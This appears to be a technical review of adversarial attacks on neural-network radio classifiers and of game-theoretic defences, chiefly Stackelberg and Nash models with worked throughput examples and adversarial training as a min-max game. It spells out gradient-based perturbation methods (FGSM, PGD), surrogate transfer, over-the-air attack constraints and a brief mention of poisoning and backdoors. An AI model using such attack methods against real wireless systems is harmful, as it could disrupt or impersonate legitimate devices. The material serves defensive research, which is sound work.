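# Game-theoretic defences for machine-learned classifiers in wireless networks: Stackelberg models and whether the defences transfer

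## Learned radio classifiers and the attacks on them

A radio classifier is a trained model, usually a neural network, that labels a received signal. The label may name the signal's modulation or its sender, or mark a channel as busy or free. An attacker can mislead the classifier by adding a small signal to its input, corrupting its training data, or jamming at a well-chosen moment. Game-theoretic defences model this contest as a game in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Many use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it. A defence that works in the modelled game may not transfer, meaning that it may fail against attacks or under conditions that the game omits.

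### What a classifier receives and returns

A transmitter encodes data by changing the amplitude and phase of a carrier wave. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, and at each sampling instant records two numbers, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q. The pair forms one complex number, $I + jQ$, whose magnitude is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. Many radio classifiers take a short run of these raw I/Q samples as input. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, mostly used 128 samples at a time, which gives the network a 2 × 128 grid of real numbers. Other systems first turn the samples into a spectrogram, a chart of the signal's energy by time and frequency. The network computes a score for each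 possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

Noise comes with every sample. Engineers state its strength through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), on the logarithmic decibel scale:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, at 20 dB the signal is a hundred times stronger, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times stronger.

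Modulation classification identifies, from the waveform, the scheme the sender used to encode the data. BPSK uses two phases and carries one bit per symbol, QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase and carries four bits. A listener who cannot identify the scheme is unlikely to recover the bits. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2020) trained networks to distinguish eight schemes. Accuracy was nearly 90% at high SNR and 40% at −10 dB, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

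Spectrum sensing decides whether a channel is in use. In cognitive radio, unlicensed "secondary" users may use a band while its licensed "primary" user is silent, so the sensor must also tell primary signals from secondary ones. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes how an attacker can imitate a primary user's signal so that secondary users leave the band. Selfish attackers want the band for themselves, while malicious ones want to stop the sharing. Deep networks can do the sensing. *SpectrumFM* (2025) discusses a further check on whether the signal behaves normally once sensing has found the band occupied.

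Device identification, or radio-frequency fingerprinting, recognises a transmitter by the flaws in its hardware. Oscillators, mixers and amplifiers deviate slightly from their specifications, which leaves traces in the waveform without disrupting communication. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for ten transmitters that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power protocol for connected devices. Their neural networks identified the correct transmitter more than 92% of the time on recordings from several days.

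### Kinds of attack and degrees of knowledge

An evasion attack alters the inputs of an already trained classifier. The added signal is an adversarial perturbation, and its strength is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which has the same form as the SNR:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{signal}}}$$

A perturbation at −20 dB has one hundredth of the signal's power.

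A poisoning attack acts earlier, on the data or updates from which the classifier learns. It may lower overall accuracy or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the attacker can use later. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) studies backdoor attacks. An inference attack extracts information about the model or its training data without changing the classifier's decisions. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) includes all of these attacks in its taxonomy for wireless systems and lists backdoors as a separate class called Trojan attacks.

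Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one. In fingerprinting, an untargeted attack locks out a legitimate device, and a targeted attack lets the attacker pass as that device. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) calls these misclassification and impersonation.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defender's full model, including its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and typically builds a surrogate model, an imitation trained on the attacker's own recordings or on observed behaviour. The attacker computes a perturbation against the surrogate and relies on attack transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another. Some authors also call an attack black-box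 when the attacker holds the defender's training data, a case that Ma and colleagues class as grey-box.

In their measurements, attacks transferred better between similar models. Perturbations transferred between LSTM and GRU networks, both recurrent, with success rates of about 87% to 90%, but the rate fell as low as 49.4% from a recurrent surrogate to a convolutional victim. The ceiling is 90% because, at high power, a single perturbation for all inputs pushes every packet towards the same one of the ten devices, and the packets that really came from that device still count as correctly classified.

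### A perturbation from the gradient

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Gradient-based attacks run this process in reverse: they hold the parameters fixed and change the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came to radio from image recognition, does this in one step:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(\theta, x), y)\big)$$

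Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its true label, $f$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. For each I and Q value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same amount, $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the total change back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

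In image work $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Flowers and colleagues tied it to power instead. For a signal with unit energy per symbol and $s$ samples per symbol, a perturbation with a PSR of $R$ decibels requires

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10^{R/10}}{2s}}$$

The 2 appears because each complex sample changes by $\pm\epsilon$ in both I and Q. With eight samples per symbol and a PSR of −10 dB, $\epsilon$ is about 0.079. At that strength, the attack reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy to below that of random guessing, and ordinary noise needed about six times the power to do the same damage. Of three networks that took 128, 256 and 512 samples, the one with the longest input was the most accurate under very weak perturbations but the least accurate once the PSR rose above −15 dB.

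Fingerprinting classifiers were at least as fragile. Ma and colleagues used PGD with full knowledge of a convolutional network and cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% at a PSR of −30 dB. Noise of equal power had hardly any effect. Impersonation required far more power. At −30 dB, the network assigned only 21.3% of packets the identity that the attacker had chosen, and the attack needed −5 dB to reach 98.9%.

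### From the classifier's input to the open air

These figures are for direct access, in which the attacker changes the numbers that enter the classifier. Flowers and colleagues distinguished this from two kinds of over-the-air attack. In "self-protect" attacks, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. In "cover" attacks, a separate device sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the receiving antenna. Direct access gives a worst case for the classifier, but it requires the attacker to have broken into the receiver's processing chain.

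Open RAN, an architecture for mobile networks with standardised interfaces, lets third-party applications read and sometimes write shared network data. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a malicious application with excessive permissions. The malicious application records another application's inputs and output labels, trains a surrogate model on them, and then alters the shared data. Because some of these applications must act within 10 milliseconds to a second, the attack can use a universal perturbation, which is computed once and added to every input.

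An attacker outside the network has to use the air, and the perturbation then passes through a channel of its own. In simplified form, the receiver obtains

$$r = h_s x + h_a \delta + n$$

where $x$ is the legitimate signal, $\delta$ the perturbation and $n$ the noise, and where $h_s$ and $h_a$ describe how each path weakens the wave and shifts its phase. An attacker who misjudges $h_a$ loses more than strength. A relative phase shift of half a cycle reverses the sign of every entry in $\delta$, and a perturbation built to raise the loss may then lower it.

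Timing errors also weaken attacks. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, between the perturbation and the classifier's input window raised accuracy under attack by up to 20 percentage points. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate restored about 10 points of accuracy. A separate attacking device must also detect a packet before it can align with it, so it misses the start. Ma and colleagues imitated this by leaving the start of each LoRa packet untouched and adding a delay of up to a millisecond. The shortened perturbation did worse than a complete one but better than an unsynchronised one, and extra power closed much of the gap with the complete one.

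They then combined the delay with a different surrogate architecture and different devices, and the classifier still misclassified 81.7% of packets at a PSR of −18 dB. That result weakens the view that an attacker needs inside knowledge. However, the team added the perturbation in software to the spectrogram at the classifier's input rather than sending it over the air, and the surrogate represented signals the same way the victim did.

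Transmit power limits every radio attack, and a sender that perturbs its own signal must divide that power between the signal and the perturbation. The sender must also keep the message readable, so the attack is judged partly by the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. For BPSK, Flowers and colleagues drove an eavesdropper's accuracy to almost zero at a PSR of −4 dB with no noticeable rise in bit errors, but only when the SNR exceeded 15 dB. At −4 dB the perturbation carries two fifths of the signal's power, so it is much larger than the imperceptible changes used in image attacks. The same perturbation on 16-QAM, whose symbols lie closer together, corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without bit error rates, which *Replicating the Signature* notes are missing from most work on misclassification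 in fingerprinting.

A perturbation's visibility still matters, but Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-Domain Constraints* that comparing waveforms by eye cannot show how well it is hidden, because noise and interference alter a received waveform anyway. The perturbation's spread over frequency is a better indicator. FGSM spreads energy across the whole band, and an ordinary receiver filter removes whatever falls outside the signal's own part of the band.

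### Whose classifier is it?

In some studies the classifier belongs to a friendly receiver and the perturbation is the attack. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, examined a receiver that uses only 32 I/Q pairs to identify LoRa devices and screen out impostors. A perturbation made for one of these tasks often did much less harm to the other, so they combined the gradients of both tasks to make a perturbation that worked on either. Their defence was adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data.

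In other studies the classifier belongs to an eavesdropper and the perturbation is the defence. Hameed and colleagues considered a transmitter that hides its modulation from an eavesdropper while the intended receiver, unaware of the change, decodes as usual. The transmitter computes a PGD perturbation against the eavesdropper's classifier, or against a surrogate, and limits it to about 7% of the signal's energy. At high SNR this perturbation substantially reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy, while random noise of the same size had little effect. It caused few extra bit errors for simple modulation schemes but many for 64-QAM. A variant that accounted for bit errors during the optimisation avoided some of them. A hostile sender attacking a friendly receiver has an easier task, because it doesn't need to keep any message intact.

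The side that perturbs the signal is therefore called the attacker in some papers and the defender in others, although the mathematics of the perturbation is the same. Any game built on these results has to state who owns the classifier, who moves first and what each side is trying to preserve.

### Why a fixed defence invites a response

Hameed and colleagues also strengthened the intruder by retraining its classifier on signals from 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest. The retrained classifier identified more than 60% of signals, even under an idealised perturbation that took the exact channel noise into account. The transmitter could counter this with a stronger error-correcting code, which sends fewer data bits per symbol but allows larger perturbations.

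Later experiments follow the same sequence of attack, defence and adapted attack. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, FGSM changed the eavesdropper's decision on 91.88% of signals, and a filter in front of the classifier cut this to 41.08%. The transmitter then confined its perturbation to the frequencies that the filter lets through, and the rate rose to 90.17%.

In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) studied an eavesdropper that classifies Wi-Fi devices as trusted or untrusted. When the transmitter added perturbations computed against the intended receiver's classifier, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell from about 88% to as little as 20%. The eavesdropper then switched from I/Q samples to a time-frequency representation, which kept its accuracy at around 80% in the more favourable of two settings because the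 perturbation fell mostly on frequencies that matter little for the decision. Accuracy fell again when the transmitter knew of the switch and computed its perturbation for the new representation.

None of these three groups formulated a game, Nash or Stackelberg. They tested moves and replies one at a time, and the value of each move depended on whether the other side had adapted to it yet. A defender who settles on a method after testing it only against the current attack gives the attacker a fixed target to optimise against. In a game-theoretic model, the defender compares options by how well each performs after the opponent has responded. This requires a list of the opponent's possible responses, and the guarantee covers only the responses on that list.

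## Nash and Stackelberg games: what changes when the defender commits first

Game theory describes a contest by its players, the strategies open to each of them, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how well a combination of strategies turns out for a player. A pure strategy is a single action. With a mixed strategy, a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities and judges the strategy by its average payoff. In a Nash game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower sees that commitment before choosing, so the same payoffs can lead to a different outcome than in a Nash game.

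### A transmitter and an attacker

Suppose that in every time slot a transmitter either defends its link, for example with a stronger error-correcting code, or sends without protection. An attacker either attacks or stays silent. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Each cell gives the transmitter's payoff, which is its throughput as a fraction of the link's maximum rate, and then the attacker's.

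| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.25, −0.35 | 0.30, −0.30 |
| No defence | 0.05, −0.15 | 0.46, −0.46 |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of the transmitter's throughput, minus a further 0.10 if it attacks. The 0.10 might represent the battery energy an attack uses.

A player's best response is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If the transmitter always defends, the attacker's best response is silence, because an attack would reduce throughput by only 0.05 and carry a penalty of 0.10. If the attacker is silent, the transmitter does best to drop the defence, for a payoff of 0.46. The attacker then does best to attack, and the transmitter to defend again, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

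### The Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. For a transmitter $T$ and an attacker $A$ with payoffs $u_T$ and $u_A$, the pair $(\sigma_T^*, \sigma_A^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for all alternatives $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_A$,

$$u_T(\sigma_T^*,\sigma_A^*) \ge u_T(\sigma_T,\sigma_A^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_A(\sigma_T^*,\sigma_A^*) \ge u_A(\sigma_T^*,\sigma_A).$$

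*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) points out that the players need not act at the same instant, as long as each chooses without knowing the other's move.

In the example both players must randomise, and a player randomises only when its two actions pay equally well. Let $p$ be the probability that the transmitter defends. An attack on a defended link changes the attacker's payoff by 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and an attack on an undefended link changes it by 0.41 − 0.10 = 0.31. The attacker is indifferent when

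$$-0.05\,p + 0.31\,(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{31}{36} \approx 0.861.$$

Let $q$ be the probability of an attack. The transmitter is indifferent when defending and not defending give the same throughput:

$$0.25\,q + 0.30\,(1-q) = 0.05\,q + 0.46\,(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.444.$$

Either action then gives a throughput of 0.278. Each player's payoffs determine how often the other defends or attacks.

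### The leader's problem

A Stackelberg leader solves an optimisation problem with another one inside it. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower, the problem is

$$\max_{\sigma_L}\ \max_{\sigma_F \in BR(\sigma_L)} u_L(\sigma_L,\sigma_F), \qquad BR(\sigma_L) = \arg\max_{\sigma_F} u_F(\sigma_L,\sigma_F).$$

At the lower level, the follower finds the set $BR(\sigma_L)$ of best responses to each commitment $\sigma_L$. At the upper level, the leader picks the commitment that gives it the best payoff once the follower has responded.

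The second "max" in the leader's formula is a tie-breaking rule. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader. A solution under this rule is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, describes an efficient way to solve the problem in finite games. For each pure response of the follower, one finds the leader's best commitment among those that make this response optimal, and then takes the best of the results. Each step is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear in the leader's probabilities. The example needs two steps:

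- Silence is a best response if $p \ge 31/36$. Throughput is then $0.46 - 0.16p$, which falls as $p$ rises, so the best choice is $p = 31/36$, with a throughput of 0.322.
- An attack is a best response if $p \le 31/36$. Throughput is then $0.05 + 0.20p$, which is highest at the same $p$, where it is 0.222.

The transmitter therefore commits to defending with probability 31/36. The attacker stays silent, and throughput is 0.322 instead of 0.278.

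At exactly 31/36, this result depends on the tie-breaking rule, because the attacker does equally well by attacking or staying silent. If the transmitter rounded down and committed to 0.861, attacking would be the better choice. If it commits to 0.87 instead, silence is strictly better for the attacker, and throughput is still 0.321.

Such ties are typical. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. "Unstable" means that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Von Stengel and Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the strong equilibrium's payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against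 the leader. The payoff is therefore robust to the tie-breaking rule, but the exact strategy that the formula returns usually isn't.

### The gain comes from deterrence

The transmitter defends equally often in both solutions, apart from the small safety margin, but the attacker behaves differently. At $p = 31/36$ an attack lowers throughput from 0.322 to 0.222. In the Nash equilibrium the attacker attacks in 44.4% of slots, which reduces average throughput by 0.044 and accounts for the whole gap between 0.322 and 0.278. Commitment makes attacking unprofitable, although each attack would still do the same damage.

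*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises this result to any two-by-two game with this pattern of payoffs. It studies an inspector who can check only some of the time and an inspectee who may break the rules. The inspector commits to the same inspection probability as in the Nash equilibrium, but the inspectee stops violating. The inspector's payoff rises and the inspectee's is unchanged. In the transmitter example, the attacker's average payoff is −0.322 in both the Nash and Stackelberg solutions.

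Committing first helps the transmitter only if it cannot go back on the commitment. Once the attacker is silent, the transmitter would prefer to drop its defence for a payoff of 0.46, and an attacker that expects this will not be deterred. If the transmitter merely announced its defence, both players would therefore be back in the Nash game. The inspection paper makes the commitment binding with an imagined "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the other side can verify. A radio might instead use firmware that its operator cannot quickly change.

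A Stackelberg outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium, though descriptions in the jamming literature can blur this point. *Stackelberg Game Approaches for Anti-jamming Defence in Wireless Networks* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Stackelberg equilibrium as one in which no player gains by deviating alone. For the leader, this is true only if the follower can react to the deviation.

D'Oro, Galluccio and colleagues (2014), in *Defeating jamming with the power of silence*, analysed a jamming game with a similar payoff structure but no learned classifier. A node under attack encodes data in the length of the silences between its packets, which a jammer that reacts to transmissions cannot erase. The node chooses the maximum silence $x$, and the jammer chooses the average length $y$ of its jamming signal. The jammer's payoff is

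$$U_J(x,y) = -C(x,y) - c\,y\,P,$$

where $C$ is the node's data rate, $P$ the jammer's power and $c$ the weight it places on energy. The team solved the game both with simultaneous moves and with the node as leader, and found that both players did better in the Stackelberg equilibrium. The jammer gains too, unlike the attacker in the two-by-two example, so a leader's advantage need not come at the follower's expense.

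### When the order of moves matters

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies,

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

The left side is what player 1 can secure by committing first, and the right side is what it gets when player 2 commits first. Because they are equal, committing first neither helps nor hurts, and Conitzer notes that optimal commitments and Nash strategies coincide in such games. The example becomes zero-sum if the attacker's payoff includes no penalty for attacking. The attacker then does better by attacking whatever the transmitter does, so the transmitter always defends, and throughput is 0.25 whichever player commits first.

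An attack cost breaks this symmetry, but only if the player who bears it moves second, because the leader's commitment can then influence whether the follower incurs it. The leader gains no such influence from a cost that depends only on its own action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives an example from spam and network intrusion rather than radio. In its Nash game, an attacker chooses an attack pattern while a defender chooses a classifier to reduce the attacker's payoff and avoid false alarms. The payoffs do not sum to zero, but the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one because the false-alarm cost depends only on the classifier and does not affect the attacker's choice. This defender would therefore gain nothing by announcing its mixed strategy first.

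The same reasoning applies if the attacker leads in the transmitter example. The attacker's best commitment is to attack with probability 0.444, which only gives the same payoffs as the Nash equilibrium.

Order also matters when the leader cannot randomise, even in a zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, Conitzer's example, a player who commits to rock always loses, while one who commits to equal probabilities is at no disadvantage. A conventional neural network always returns the same label for the same input, so deploying one commits the defender to a pure strategy. Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that a game between a poisoner and a defender who filters the training data has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and proposed an algorithm to approximate the defender's mixed strategy. Dritsoula and colleagues likewise found that their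 defender must randomise among classifiers. *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players* (2023) analyses a game in which a jammer and its opponent choose physical positions. The jammer loses nothing by revealing its position first, but an opponent who moves first can match its own Nash payoff only if it is allowed to randomise.

The transmitter example gives these results under the different rules:

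| Order of moves | Defence | Attack | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice (Nash) | 0.861 | 0.444 | 0.278 |
| Transmitter first, mixed strategies allowed | 0.861 or just above | never | 0.322 |
| Transmitter first, pure strategies only | always | never | 0.300 |
| Attacker first, mixed strategies allowed | either action | 0.444 | 0.278 |
| Attacker first, pure strategies only | always | always | 0.250 |

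A fixed defence does better than the Nash equilibrium here because it happens to deter the attack. If an attack cost less than 0.05, attacking a defended link would be profitable, and the defence would not deter it.

### What the follower must see, know and do

The figure of 0.322 rests on three premises about the attacker, and each can fail in a radio network.

To observe the commitment, the attacker has to learn a probability $p$, which no single slot reveals. An attacker that correctly records the transmitter's action in $n$ slots estimates $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near $p = 0.861$, it needs about 1,200 slots to reduce the error to 0.01, and the transmitter must keep the same policy throughout. *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists further obstacles. Changing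 channels cause a jammer to misread what it observes, surveillance may take too many resources, and an attacker that wants to stay hidden may not wait to respond.

The transmitter loses little in this example if the attacker cannot observe its commitment, because the threshold strategy it commits to is also its Nash strategy. If the attacker plays its own Nash strategy, the transmitter still gets 0.278. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, examined how often the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in games about guarding physical targets such as airports and flights. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. In randomly generated games that broke this condition, the two differed in fewer than 6% of cases when the attacker could hit only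 one target, but far more often when it could hit two or three. A defender facing several simultaneous attacks therefore needs to know whether the attacker can observe its strategy.

The defender also does worse if the attacker can observe too much. The attacker is assumed to learn the probability of defence, but not whether the defence is on in a particular slot. If it can sense this during the slot, it will attack only undefended slots, and a transmitter that defends 86.1% of the time gets about 0.265. That is less than the Nash result, and less than the 0.30 the transmitter would get by always defending.

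Korzhyk and colleagues count it as a practical advantage of the Stackelberg model that the follower needs to know only the commitment and its own payoffs, whereas in a Nash game it must also know the defender's payoffs. But a radio attacker may not know even its own payoffs, because it often cannot see whether the classifier erred or how much throughput the victim lost. If it overestimates the damage, it will attack a transmitter whose commitment should have deterred it. The defender, as leader, has to know the attacker's payoffs, and a wrong estimate of the attack cost puts the threshold in the wrong place.

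**The attacker responds optimally.** In a zero-sum game, a follower's mistakes can only help the leader, because the best response is already the worst one for the leader. Deterrence lacks this protection. At $p = 0.87$, an attacker that strikes anyway gives up only 0.003 of its own payoff but reduces throughput from 0.321 to 0.224. Bulinski and colleagues warn of this danger near an unstable commitment and point to robust methods, in which the leader assumes that the follower may choose any response within some margin $\delta$ of its best. In the example, an attack costs the attacker at least $\delta$ if

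$$p \ge \frac{0.31+\delta}{0.36}.$$

A margin of 0.02 requires defending 91.7% of the time and gives a throughput of 0.313. The transmitter thus gives up about 0.009 in throughput to protect itself against an attacker that makes small errors or accepts small losses. No commitment gives a margin above 0.05.

Optimal response is also a strong assumption for attacks on neural networks because a follower computing a perturbation usually relies on an approximate search such as projected gradient descent. If the search misses a stronger perturbation, the defender's calculated payoff is too high.

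### Who leads?

Some papers make the defender the leader, while others make the attacker the leader. These papers often model different situations. Which side should be the leader depends on whose choice is fixed first and whether the other side can see that choice before responding.

Pawlick and colleagues observe that cybersecurity models often make the defender the leader, because attackers are assumed to study a defence and adapt to it. This assumption fits an evasion attack on a deployed radio classifier, which is already fixed when the attacker begins to probe it. It also fits a jammer that can learn a transmitter's transmission patterns.

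Jia and colleagues write that the choice of leader in a jamming game depends on the scenario. Several studies they review assume that the jammer learns the user's strategy, so the user leads. In their own earlier work on channel selection, users detect the jammer's action before choosing a channel, so the jammer leads. *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks* (2022) describes a game in which one jammer leads and several legitimate users follow while competing with one another.

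In poisoning games the attacker usually moves first, because the learner trains on data that have already been corrupted. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker adds a small amount of poisoned data to a clean training set, and the learner follows by fitting its parameters to the combined data. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) uses the same order, but its attacker slightly alters the training samples. In both models the learner's "best response" is ordinary training, which minimises the loss on the data it receives and requires no knowledge of the attack.

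In a long contest, either side can be the leader, depending on where the model begins. If an operator retrains a classifier on last month's attack signals, the attacker led that round. If the attacker then studies the retrained classifier, the defender leads the next round.

### An attacker-first game against an image classifier

Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, built a Stackelberg game in which the attacker leads and a convolutional neural network follows by retraining. Their experiments used images of handwritten digits and faces, not radio signals.

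The attacker works through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into the means and variances of a Gaussian distribution and can turn such numbers back into images. It shifts the means by $\alpha^{\mu}$ and the variances by $\alpha^{\sigma}$, then decodes the result into altered images that the classifier should mistake for a chosen class. Its payoff is

$$J_L = \mathrm{error}(w) - \lambda\left(\lVert\alpha^{\mu}\rVert_F + \lVert\alpha^{\sigma}\rVert_F\right),$$

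where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, the double bars measure the size of each shift, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a large manipulation. The classifier has a retraining cost of its own, so the payoffs do not sum to a constant. The attacker has no access to the network's internals and judges each candidate by the errors it causes. It searches by simulated annealing, a trial-and-error method that makes random changes to one number at a time. The network then retrains on the original and altered images together, and the rounds continue until the attacker's payoff stops rising.

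As formulated, this is a two-level problem in which the attacker anticipates the retraining, but the algorithm scores each manipulation against the current network without working out how the network would respond. The procedure is therefore closer to an exchange of best responses than to a solution of the leader's problem. The team calls the end point a Nash equilibrium of the Stackelberg game, but a payoff that stops rising in a random search does not establish either a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium.

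For seven pairs of digits, the original network's error was 1.1–4.9%. It rose to 8.8–54.7% on test sets that included the manipulated images, and retraining on such images reduced it to 3.6–6.4%. For eight pairs of faces, the manipulations raised the error to 28–44%, and retraining reduced it to 9.6–26.5%.

The comparison by Chivukula and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that their classifiers are the most secure against various types of attack. They also trained networks on images from other attacks, including FGSM, and tested them on the new manipulations, where the FGSM-trained network had error rates of 27% to 38% on digits. They did not report how their own hardened network performed against FGSM. The attacker also had no turn after the final retraining, so the low error rates come from a contest in which the defender moved last, whereas a deployed classifier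 faces attackers who move after it.

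## Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game

Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed to maximise a classifier's loss, to prepare it for attackers who move after it. The method comes from image recognition and can naturally be read as a Stackelberg game. The defender leads by committing to the classifier's weights, and the attacker follows by choosing the most damaging perturbation within its limits for each input.

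### From images to radio signals

For images, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ largest, changing each pixel of the image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses the weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and their labels $y$. The game is zero-sum, but the order of moves can still matter because the defender commits to one network, a pure strategy.

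For radio signals, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, modelled a separate transmitter whose perturbation reaches a modulation classifier through its own channel. They designed attacks and did not formulate a game, but their received-signal model fits into the min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,H_s,H_a,n}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\le P} L\big(f(\theta,\,H_s x+H_a\delta+n),\,y\big)\Big].$$

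The diagonal matrices $H_s$ and $H_a$ hold the channel gains for the signal and the perturbation at each sample, $n$ is noise, and $P$ is the attacker's power budget. The budget limits the power the attacker transmits, but the classifier receives $H_a\delta$, so a better channel for the attacker has the same effect as a larger budget.

The budget also limits total energy, so the attacker can concentrate its power in a few samples. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the received signal, the strongest perturbation to first order is

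$$\delta=\sqrt{P}\,\frac{H_a^{*}g}{\lVert H_a^{*}g\rVert_2},$$

where $H_a^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose of $H_a$. This corrects for the channel's phase shift and puts more power into the samples that the channel carries well. A limit of $\epsilon$ on each of $N$ real values allows a total energy of at most $N\epsilon^2$, but an attacker with that much energy to spend freely has many other options. Training with a per-sample limit covers only some of them.

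The position of the average depends on what the attacker knows. In the formula above, the attacker chooses $\delta$ after learning the channels and the noise. An attacker that knows only their statistics must choose one perturbation for all cases, so the average over $H_s$, $H_a$ and $n$ moves inside the maximisation. This attacker can never do better than the fully informed one. Kim and colleagues found a large difference in practice. Perturbations designed without regard to the channel failed to fool the classifier, and those designed for one receiver's channel did not fool another receiver.

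### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how the channel changes the outcome. It computes a score $w\cdot r+b$ from the received signal $r$ and chooses between the labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ by the score's sign. The normalised margin

$$m=\frac{y\,(w\cdot r+b)}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

is the signal's distance from the decision boundary, and it is positive if the label is correct. Suppose the attacker's channel multiplies its perturbation by a gain $h>0$, and the perturbation's amplitude $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is at most $\rho$. The best attack pushes straight towards the boundary, with $\delta^{*}=-y\rho\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2$, and leaves a margin of $m-h\rho$.

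If a classifier has a margin of 0.5 and the attacker transmits a perturbation of amplitude 0.3, a channel gain of 1 reduces the margin to 0.2 and the label stays correct. At a gain of 2, the perturbation shifts the margin by 0.6, to −0.1, and the classifier errs. The label flips once the gain exceeds 5/3. The attacker may be able to reach that gain just by moving closer to the receiver, with the same method and transmit power. A guarantee that covers received perturbations of up to 0.3 therefore does not cover this attack at a gain of 2.

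The linear case also has an easy solution. For any loss $\ell$ that falls as the score moves towards the correct side,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell\big(y(w\cdot(r+h\delta)+b)\big)=\ell\big(y(w\cdot r+b)-h\rho\lVert w\rVert_2\big).$$

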